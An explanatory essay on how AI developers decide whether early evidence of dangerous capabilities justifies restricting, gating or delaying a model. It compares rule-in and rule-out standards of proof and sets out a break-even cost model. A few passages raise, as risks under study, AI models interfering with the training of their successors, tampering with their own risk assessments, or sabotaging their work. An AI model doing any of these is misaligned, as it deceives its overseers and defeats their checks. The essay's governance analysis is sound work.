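# When early evidence of dangerous capabilities justifies delaying or restricting an AI model

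## Capability tests and release decisions

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check, for instance, whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-protected computer systems on its own. The first results are often inconclusive. The company must then release the model anyway, limit who can use it, or wait for better evidence. Neither the companies nor outside researchers have agreed on how strong the evidence must be to justify a limit or a delay.

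Suppose a company plans to launch a finished model in three weeks. Its policy requires much stronger protections once a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. In four days of testing, the model has done this twice. But the testers tried only five targets, one success came after a hint, and nobody has yet given the model the better tools a serious attacker would build for it. Determining whether the model meets the policy's threshold would take another six weeks. OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026 with an upcoming model, Astra. Based on a few days of results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the most dangerous level of hacking ability it tracks.

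### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the limit of what current systems can do. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google counts a model as frontier if its general ability is close to or greater than that of Google's other models. A developer usually makes many versions of a model from one training run. Google treats these as the same model, but checks whether a later version has gained enough ability to need a new assessment. The version that customers get may therefore differ slightly from the one that testers examined.

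A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it used to judge Astra, describes two kinds. Every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a danger level. Slower investigations can follow, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or outside evaluators run laboratory studies. OpenAI's questions on biological weapons cover every stage from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

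To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses a request and gives it the best supporting software available. This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. It is never complete, so OpenAI treats any single round of it as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some tests instead measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

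Capability tests do not measure harm. A model can get a perfect score on a hacking test and hurt nobody if malicious users cannot access the ability and the model does not use it unprompted. Safeguards are meant to secure both conditions. To guard against malicious users, a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor use and cut off abusers, or admit only people it trusts. To guard against a model that might act harmfully by itself, the developer can train it to behave better, monitor its actions and restrict what it can access. Security controls protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Most of these measures block the dangerous ability without removing it, so a developer that has misjudged the ability may also have misjudged how strong the safeguards need to be.

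### The forms a release can take

People often talk about release as a yes-or-no matter, but a developer has at least five options.

In a general release, anyone can use the model through the company's servers, with the safeguards running. The company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model later. Gated access limits a whole model, or one of its abilities, to approved users. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that advanced cybersecurity work with the model would start with a small group of testers. Google also separates general releases from small private ones, and may let trusted outsiders try a model before the full capability assessment if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

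A company can also delay a model's development or its launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Keeping the model internal mostly prevents misuse by the public, but it doesn't prevent theft of the weights, and it may do little to stop the model from misbehaving when its own developer uses it. Google has a separate category for high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems or automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the possibility that a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors.

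Publishing the weights is the other extreme. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and Google warns that this may let people remove the safeguards. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, a weak test result can matter much more for this decision than for others. Two successes in five attempts might be an excellent reason to hold back a model's weights that month without being a good reason to abandon the model.

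### How safety frameworks connect tests to decisions

Most leading developers have published policies, called safety frameworks, that set out in advance how test results should guide release decisions. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks as of December 2025.

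The frameworks share a basic plan. The company names a threat, such as an amateur making a known biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become serious. That level of ability becomes its capability threshold. The company tests its models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the company must put matching, stronger safeguards in place or, if it can't, hold the model back. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

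OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the company's framework, which centres on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels so that a model does not reach one unnoticed between assessments.

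Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The policy now lists thresholds and two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more demanding set to the whole industry but will not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

### How much capability, how much risk, how much evidence

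Calling a model too dangerous to release involves three judgments, and discussions of AI policy often run them together.

One question is what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger safeguards. For hacking, OpenAI's Critical level includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" ("hardened" means specially protected against attack).

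Another kind of threshold, a risk threshold, sets how much extra chance of a given amount of harm is acceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper summarised by GovAI, gives a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds directly address what people care about, whereas capabilities are only a proxy for it, but risk is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that frontier AI has no comparable history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. (The Forum also discusses thresholds based on the computing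 power used in training, which are easy to measure but useful only as a first filter.) *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

A developer's standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before it acts as if a model has crossed a capability threshold. Two companies with the same threshold and the same test results can make different release decisions because their standards of proof differ. Suppose experts at both companies conclude from the tests that there is a 30 percent chance the model has crossed the threshold. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would launch the model, while one that acts at 10 percent would hold it back.

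A risk threshold and a standard of proof are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities. The risk threshold limits the chance of harm, while the standard of proof concerns the chance that the model has a certain ability, given the test results. With good enough numbers, a developer could include its uncertainty about the ability in its estimate of the risk, and would not need a separate standard of proof. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the model has the ability, and that releasing a model with that ability without safeguards would bring a 2 percent chance of disaster within a year. Releasing this model without safeguards would then add a 0.6 percent chance of disaster within a year, assuming that a model without the ability adds none, and the developer could compare that figure with its limit. However, the 2 percent is made up, and nobody can yet measure figures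 like it.

The 2 percent here is an invented figure, and no developer has the data to supply a real one. Developers therefore fall back on capability thresholds, which a model either has or hasn't reached. Test results seldom give a clear yes or no, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has reached a threshold.

The frameworks give little help with that decision. OpenAI considers test scores but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Google expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. In practice, each company sets its standard of proof case by case, often after seeing the results.

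### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever standard a company adopts, it decides without knowing for certain what the model can do. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Released without adequate safeguards | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the dangerous capability** | Miss | Justified restriction |
| **Model lacks the dangerous capability** | Justified release | False alarm |

A release counts as a miss if the model had the dangerous capability and lacked adequate safeguards, even if nobody ever exploits the capability. A restriction counts as a false alarm if the model did not have the capability. Both terms describe how the decision turned out, so a company can weigh its evidence sensibly and still end up with either outcome. Releasing a dangerous model with adequate safeguards is neither a miss nor a false alarm. OpenAI places its general release of Astra, which it announced in *Safety overview*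 (2026), in that category.

For a given set of test results, a company that demands less proof of danger before restricting a model will have fewer misses but more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both. An attack may reveal a miss, or outsiders may find the ability after launch, but a false alarm can go unnoticed for good. Discovering one requires the company to keep testing a model it has already held back, and even a long run of failed attempts may only mean that the testers didn't try the right thing.

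### Why a new model is an emerging risk

Other fields have also had to act on thin evidence about new hazards. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) defines emerging risks in its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) as new risks, or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. Managers can recognise patterns in familiar risks and use routines that have worked before, but when a risk is emerging they are unsure of its consequences, its probability or both. The IRGC warns that focusing on likelihood or impact early on can mislead, because the usual ways of projecting losses don't work under that much uncertainty.

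A new frontier model fits both halves of the definition. Hacking and biological weapons are old dangers under a new condition, because the model might put them within reach of people who lacked the skill. AI that greatly speeds up AI research would be a new risk. Of IRGC's three types, the closest match is risk from new products and technologies, where there is little science or experience to help predict the consequences and somebody has to decide whether to authorise the product at all. IRGC's examples of this type were nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

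IRGC expects an emerging risk to become familiar over time, as organisations gather information and learn to manage it. This fits AI models imperfectly. Experience with earlier models helps a developer judge the next one, but companies build new models to do things earlier ones could not, and there is no record of those new abilities. Developers also have little time to learn. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and at that pace a developer may be deciding whether to release a new model before it has learned much from the use of the previous one.

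## Showing a capability is present, or failing to rule it out

### Two standards of proof

Under a rule-in standard, a developer restricts a model once the evidence shows that it has the dangerous capability. Until then, the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. A rule-out standard reverses the burden of proof, so the developer restricts the model unless the evidence shows that it lacks the capability. The restriction could be anything from a filter on one topic to a cancelled launch.

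The difference is easy to state in probabilities. Let p be the chance, given all the test results, that the model has crossed the capability threshold. A company with a rule-in standard restricts the model when p is above some high figure, say 90 percent. A company with a rule-out standard restricts it unless p is below some low figure, say 5 percent. Both would restrict a model at 97 percent and release one at 1 percent, but they would treat every model between 5 and 90 percent differently. (These figures are invented.)

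Anthropic used both kinds of threshold in one of its biology tests, a set of long virology tasks. A score below 50 percent ruled the capability out, a score above 80 percent ruled it in, and a score in between meant more testing was needed. If a model scored 65 percent a week before launch, a company that restricts models only when the capability is ruled in would launch on schedule, while a company that requires it to be ruled out would add safeguards first or wait.

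### From preset tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic has rewritten its evidence standard twice since 2023 and published its reasons each time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary level, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical threshold for one danger, that a model could survive and copy itself without human help. It listed five example tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours each, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the next safety level. Anthropic then had to have the stronger safeguards in place or pause training. The policy set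 no such threshold for biological weapons because the company was still developing the tests with outside experts.

This was a rule-in standard with a deliberately sensitive test. Work on a model that passed two tasks out of five could go ahead without anybody arguing that the model was safe. Anthropic tried to compensate by setting the tests to trigger below the level that worried it, with a sixfold margin that it later dropped. Once a test had triggered, the burden of proof shifted, and training could resume without new safeguards only if a thorough analysis showed that the test had been too cautious.

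Problems with the preset tests appeared within a year. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though the company thought the resulting risk was minimal. It also concluded that the self-copying abilities it had first considered wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards after all, and turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. If a model had passed half of the original tasks, the policy would have produced a false alarm by Anthropic's later judgment.

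In October 2024 Anthropic put the burden of proof on the case for release. To keep a model at ASL-2, its staff had to argue that the model was far enough below every capability threshold. They had to map the likely routes to harm and argue convincingly that no route they had left out carried substantial risk. They also had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain the results. The tests had to use versions of the model without safety training and give testers the resources a realistic attacker would have. Staff also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would judge the case. If it failed, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

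That last rule makes this a rule-out standard. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that there could be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. To rule it out, staff had to show only that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely available methods of improving it advanced surprisingly fast.

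The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives practical reasons for the change. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be more cautious than the real danger warranted. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The fallback rule was still in force under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) when the company prepared to launch Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

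The most direct test was an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in Opus 4's system card, the technical report published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points, for an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

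So Opus 4 scored on the safe side of the line, but Anthropic still decided that the result was too close to rule the capability out. The arithmetic supports that decision. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have reached 2.8, and a shift of 2.5 points is small next to the uncertainty in either group's score. The upper line, however, was out of reach. With the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans from everybody using Opus 4 would have given an uplift of only 4 times. (Anthropic gave a raw uplift of 0.8 as another sign of significant risk. If that means a gain of 80 points, it was out of reach too.) Given that control score, the trial could not have shown that the capability was present.

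The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, like an earlier model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
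| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | A fully workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| Laboratory biology benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some steps toward making a weapon, but that it also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors too. Anthropic added that written plans are a weak proxy for making a weapon, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

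Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The model still went on general sale, and the new restrictions on its use covered only help with weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users type and what the model answers, blocked a narrow range of content in real time. They were mainly meant to stop long chains of help toward a weapon, so a user could still look up a single common fact such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a large file, these limits would slow down a thief trying to copy them and make the theft easier to notice.

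According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these safeguards before it needed them because it expected one of its next models to come close to the threshold. If it had started only after seeing the Opus 4 results, the same doubt would have forced it to choose between delaying the launch and finding a stopgap.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI faced a similar decision over ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, which could research a question across many sources, operate a web browser and run commands on a computer. A model met OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but had chosen to treat the launch as High anyway. Transformer's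 *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had done so in biology, and that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests.

Those tests could have underestimated or overestimated the agent's abilities. OpenAI treated the results as a lower bound, as it does with any round of elicitation. But an agent with a browser can also score well by looking up answers, without having the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI also warned that its margins of error might be too narrow for small sets of questions. They reflected how much the agent's answers varied between attempts, but left out much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The results therefore could neither establish nor rule out that a novice would get meaningful help.

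OpenAI released the agent with extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent would refuse requests that might be meant to help produce a biological weapon, and that a separate system would flag suspicious requests for expert review. An OpenAI staff member said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure that the model was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as a precaution other developers could copy.

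Anthropic and OpenAI both added filters, but for different reasons. Anthropic's policy required it to treat Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold once it could not make the case that the model was below it. OpenAI presented its decision as a voluntary precaution, which leaves it freer to choose differently next time. The two decisions show that developers will add filters on weak evidence. Because neither company delayed a launch or turned customers away, the decisions are much poorer evidence of what the companies would do if holding a model back were the only adequate restriction.

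### The zone of ambiguity and the 2026 policy

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Several models had clearly come near a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had sought better evidence, including a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

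The rule-out standard still worked inside Anthropic despite this, as the company applied the safeguards and carried on. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we could not rule it out" proved a weak argument. Anthropic gave two other reasons for rewriting the policy: governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the policy's highest levels alone.

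The new version replaced the affirmative case about capability with a broader argument about risk. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. A developer can make this argument without proving that the model lacks the ability, if it shows that the safeguards will hold. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, partly because such a system might do much of the research behind its own risk assessment and could tamper with it.

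In each of its regular risk reports, Anthropic has to state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised as a chain of numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among its limitations.

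This is stricter than the 2024 policy about what a developer should argue, but looser about what happens if the argument fails. Anthropic has dropped the rule that it would act as though a model had crossed the threshold. It recommends strong arguments, among other measures, but doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, apart from some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The change makes little practical difference for basic biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 regardless, but it could matter a great deal for more dangerous capabilities.

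Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, was still the latest one that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. The company can be more cautious than the policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. No test score in version 3.4 would have triggered that pause.

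### The argument for requiring a rule-out

Supporters of the rule-out standard argue that doubt about a model should count against releasing it without stronger safeguards. They reason that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot put an upper limit on what it can do, and that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm.

Developers accept much of the first premise. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was not yet possible to "truly upper-bound" what a generative model can do, and someone may find a better way to draw out its abilities after release.

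Still, if skilled testers with good tools try hard and the model makes no progress, it is less likely to have the capability. If it falls far short of the threshold, this may be enough to rule the capability out. In the same tests that did not rule out ASL-3, Anthropic was satisfied that Opus 4 was not close to the next threshold, which concerned help for experts designing new weapons. A specialist who spent two days on the question found the model about as capable as an earlier one that was far below that threshold. On four of six computational biology tasks, it scored clearly below the level that would have raised doubt. However, as Anthropic pointed out in discussing another test, comparing each model with its predecessor can miss a series of small improvements that together cross a threshold.

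Whether tests can show that a model has a capability depends on the field. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system has shown that it can do so. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment in biology, which would mean letting a novice try to build a weapon. Researchers use written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work instead, and a model can do well on all of them without being able to help a real attacker succeed. In biology, a rule-in standard may therefore require proof that no acceptable experiment could supply. This strengthens the case for the rule-out standard, because proof might not come until an attack happens.

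Whether the second premise holds depends on the restriction. For Opus 4, a false alarm would have meant some extra computing and some harmless questions wrongly blocked, and Anthropic later described the cost to the company as reasonable. A miss could have helped somebody start an epidemic. When the restriction is a long delay, the comparison is much less clear. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. One can doubt this argument when a company makes it about its own products, but it is still a reason to defend the premise case by case.

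Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs a limit. If tests can never set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, some doubt remains about every model, and a developer that demanded certainty would have to restrict even very weak ones. A workable rule-out standard has to specify how unlikely a capability must be before the developer may treat it as absent. That threshold can reasonably vary with how burdensome the restriction is. A 5 percent chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon seems ample reason to run a filter, but whether it justifies withholding the model for a year is more debatable.

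### An alarm that stays on

Critics of the rule-out standard can point to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, as it had with a model the month before, and wrote in almost the same words that it had no definitive evidence. Once models pass all the easy tests, no developer can rule the capability out, so every new model triggers the standard. Outsiders then can't tell a model for which the capability could almost be ruled out from one that is plainly dangerous.

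This complaint is right that information is lost, as Anthropic's experience with governments confirms, but it is weaker as an objection about safety. If the danger may be real in every new model, then every new model should have the safeguards, and the standard has become a permanent requirement. Developers could restore some of the lost information by publishing how likely they think it is that each model has crossed the threshold and what evidence would change their minds.

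A more serious problem is that the companies themselves judge whether their results leave too much doubt. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4, but with only ASL-2 safeguards. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times, well under the line. But it scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks, in the middle zone that called for more evaluation, and Anthropic remarked that it was still below the rule-in line. Under a rule-out standard, the relevant comparison is with the rule-out line. The decision may well have been sound given the rest of the evidence, but the policy let Anthropic decide which results mattered most.

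The same problem arose with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle doubt, though a company under more commercial pressure could have stopped after determining that the model was below the threshold.

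A company also decides what its restrictions have to achieve. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer required stopping theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that misuse by many people was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from a stolen model. That may be correct, but the company changed the requirement just before it took effect.

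Written arguments and outside reviewers can limit this freedom. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, and has promised an external review whenever a report covers a model past its AI research threshold and leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. Reviewers can expose a bad argument, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision.

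### Too much confidence, too little evidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, objects that the safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. The objection is understandable. To rule out a threshold under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had missed no threat carrying substantial risk. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a claim about a new kind of system, because the claim covers threats nobody has thought of.

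There is a fair case for having a framework even if its list of dangers is incomplete, since every decision about a new technology rests on an incomplete list, and a developer with a written list is at least easier to correct. But this doesn't answer MIRI's point about confidence. If nobody can justify the claim that the list is complete, a developer who applied the rule-out standard honestly would fail it far more often than developers have so far admitted. The problem is worse for a rule-in standard, which allows release on the assumption that the tests would have caught any danger.

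Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a different complaint, which is that companies publish too little evidence for outsiders to check their conclusions. In the case of Opus 4, anybody can work out from the published scores that the uplift trial could not have reached the 5-times line. But without the plans and the detailed grading, readers can't tell whether Deloitte graded well or how serious the critical errors were. Companies have good reason to withhold some of this, since a detailed account of where a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one. Giving independent experts confidential access would address much of that concern.

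The thin evidence matters more when a company rules a capability out than when it adds safeguards because it can't. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision to activate ASL-3. Under a rule-out standard, the tests only had to leave enough doubt about whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and the published results do leave that doubt. A company that says it has ruled a capability out is asking the public to accept a release based on its tests. Greenblatt's complaint is strongest against decisions of this kind, such as the one to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

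## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

Waiting until one is 90 percent sure that a model is dangerous before restricting it is right only if the restriction would cause losses about nine-tenths as large as the harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous. A developer that uses this standard is assuming that ratio, even if it has never estimated either amount. If the harm would be a hundred times larger than the losses, the developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger reaches 1 percent.

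### The break-even probability

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model has the dangerous capability.
- L is the loss to expect over the next year if the model has the capability and the developer releases it with only ordinary safeguards.
- r is the share of that loss that the restriction would remove, from 0 for a useless restriction to 1 for a perfect one.
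- C is the cost of the restriction over the same year, which somebody pays whether or not the model is dangerous.

Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. With it, the cost is C for certain, plus the part of the loss that the restriction fails to remove, which comes to C + p(1 − r)L. Restricting is the cheaper choice when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, and that simplifies to

**p > C / (rL)**

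The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a developer is considering a year of gated access, at a cost of 200 million dollars. If the model is dangerous, a general release would bring a 5 percent chance of a 500-billion-dollar disaster within the year, so L is 25 billion. Gated access would remove 80 percent of that loss, so rL is 20 billion. The break-even probability is 200 million divided by 20 billion, or 1 percent. (These figures are invented, as are the test results and variations built on them below.)

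C and L should include everybody's costs, not only the company's. If a company paid all of C but expected to bear only 5 percent of L, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own break-even would be 20 percent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the same gap in a model of release decisions, where a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it has to bear.

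### What a positive test does to the probability

The prior is the probability, before a test, that the model is dangerous. If the prior is 0.5 percent, one in 200 models like this one is dangerous. That is below the break-even probability, so without further evidence the developer should release the model.

Now suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 20 percent of safe ones. A positive result is 4.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and this ratio is the likelihood ratio. To update, multiply the prior odds by it. Odds of 1 to 199 become 4.5 to 199, which is a probability of about 2.2 percent. This new probability is the posterior. The same sum is easier to follow with 10,000 models:

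| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Safe** | 1,990 | 7,960 | 9,950 |

Of the 2,035 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, which is again 2.2 percent. This is above the break-even rate, so the developer should restrict every flagged model. Only 5 of the other 7,965 are dangerous, about 0.06 percent, so the developer should release the unflagged models.

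Acting on the alarms is right even though about 98 percent of them are false, because acting on an alarm costs 200 million dollars and prevents an average loss of 442 million.

### Judging past alarms

If a developer following this policy restricted 31 models in a row, there would be an even chance that none of them was dangerous. By then, most onlookers would have concluded that its test was useless or its staff were timid, but they would be mistaken if the policy's inputs were correct.

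The record of past alarms can't easily settle the argument, either. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of alarms are true, a critic would need about 300 false alarms in a row, and would have to know that each was false. No developer will release that many frontier models under one policy.

It is fairer to judge a past alarm by what the developer knew at the time and whether its estimates were reasonable. A developer can check some of the formula's inputs. It can run its test on old models that everybody agrees are harmless and count how many the test flags, and it can compare the restriction's actual cost with the forecast. These checks matter because anybody who wants a restriction can use the formula to justify it by asserting an enormous L. A developer that publishes its figures before the test is harder to accuse of doing this, and it can't quietly lower L when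 the result is inconvenient.

If false alarms make staff, customers or governments less willing to accept the next restriction, C should include that harm. But when the break-even is 1 percent, a long record with no false alarms suggests that the developer is demanding too much proof, unless the tests are extremely good.

### When the answer flips

The next table shows how far each input can move, with the others held fixed, before restricting a flagged model stops being worthwhile.

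| Input | Value in the example | Restricting stops being right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | 0.5% | Below 0.22% |
| Share of safe models the test flags | 20% | Above 45% |
| Cost of the restriction | 200 million dollars | Above 442 million |
| Share of the loss it removes | 80% | Below 36% |
| Loss if the model is dangerous | 25 billion dollars | Below 11.3 billion |

Even a poor test can justify the restriction, but errors in several inputs at once could more easily reverse the decision. If the restriction cost 300 million dollars and prevented half of the loss, the break-even probability of danger would be 2.4 percent, and the alarm would no longer justify restricting the model.

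The prior can also be too high for the test to change the decision. If it is above about 7.5 percent, the probability of danger stays over 1 percent even after a clean result. A developer who thinks one new model in ten is dangerous should therefore restrict every new model until it has a better test.

This section has so far compared only gated access with no restriction, but a developer usually has milder and stricter options too. The choice among them depends on how much more loss each stricter option prevents and how much more burden it imposes.

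| Restriction | Cost (dollars) | Loss removed if dangerous | Break-even against no restriction | Break-even against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on dangerous topics | 20 million | 10 billion | 0.2% | n/a |
| Gated access for a year | 200 million | 20 billion | 1% | 1.8% |
| No outside release for a year | 2 billion | 24 billion | 8.3% | 45% |

With these figures, the filter should run on every model even before testing, since its 0.2 percent threshold is below the prior. An alarm at 2.2 percent narrowly justifies gated access. Withholding the model altogether requires near-proof, because gated access already removes most of the loss. So it was reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI to add filters in 2025 on evidence that would not have justified cancelling a launch.

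### The value of waiting

The developer in the example would release all 10,000 models without the test. Using the test, it spends 407 billion dollars restricting the flagged models and prevents 900 billion dollars in expected losses, so the test is worth about 49 million dollars per model. That is enough to pay for almost three months of gated access while the test runs. But evidence has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. The same test is worth nothing to the developer with the 10 percent prior, who would restrict the model after either result.

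Whether to wait for a test before release also depends on whether the release can be undone. Suppose a test that would settle the question takes a month, and the probability of danger is still 0.5 percent. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can release it now and switch to gated access if the result is bad. One month's share of the 20 billion dollars is 1.7 billion, so the expected loss from releasing now is about 8 million, less than the 17 million that a month of gated access costs. The company should therefore release the model and test it at the same time.

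If the company has the same model and the same evidence but plans to publish the weights, it can't reverse the release. The whole 20 billion is then at stake and the expected loss is 100 million, far more than the 17 million cost of waiting a month.

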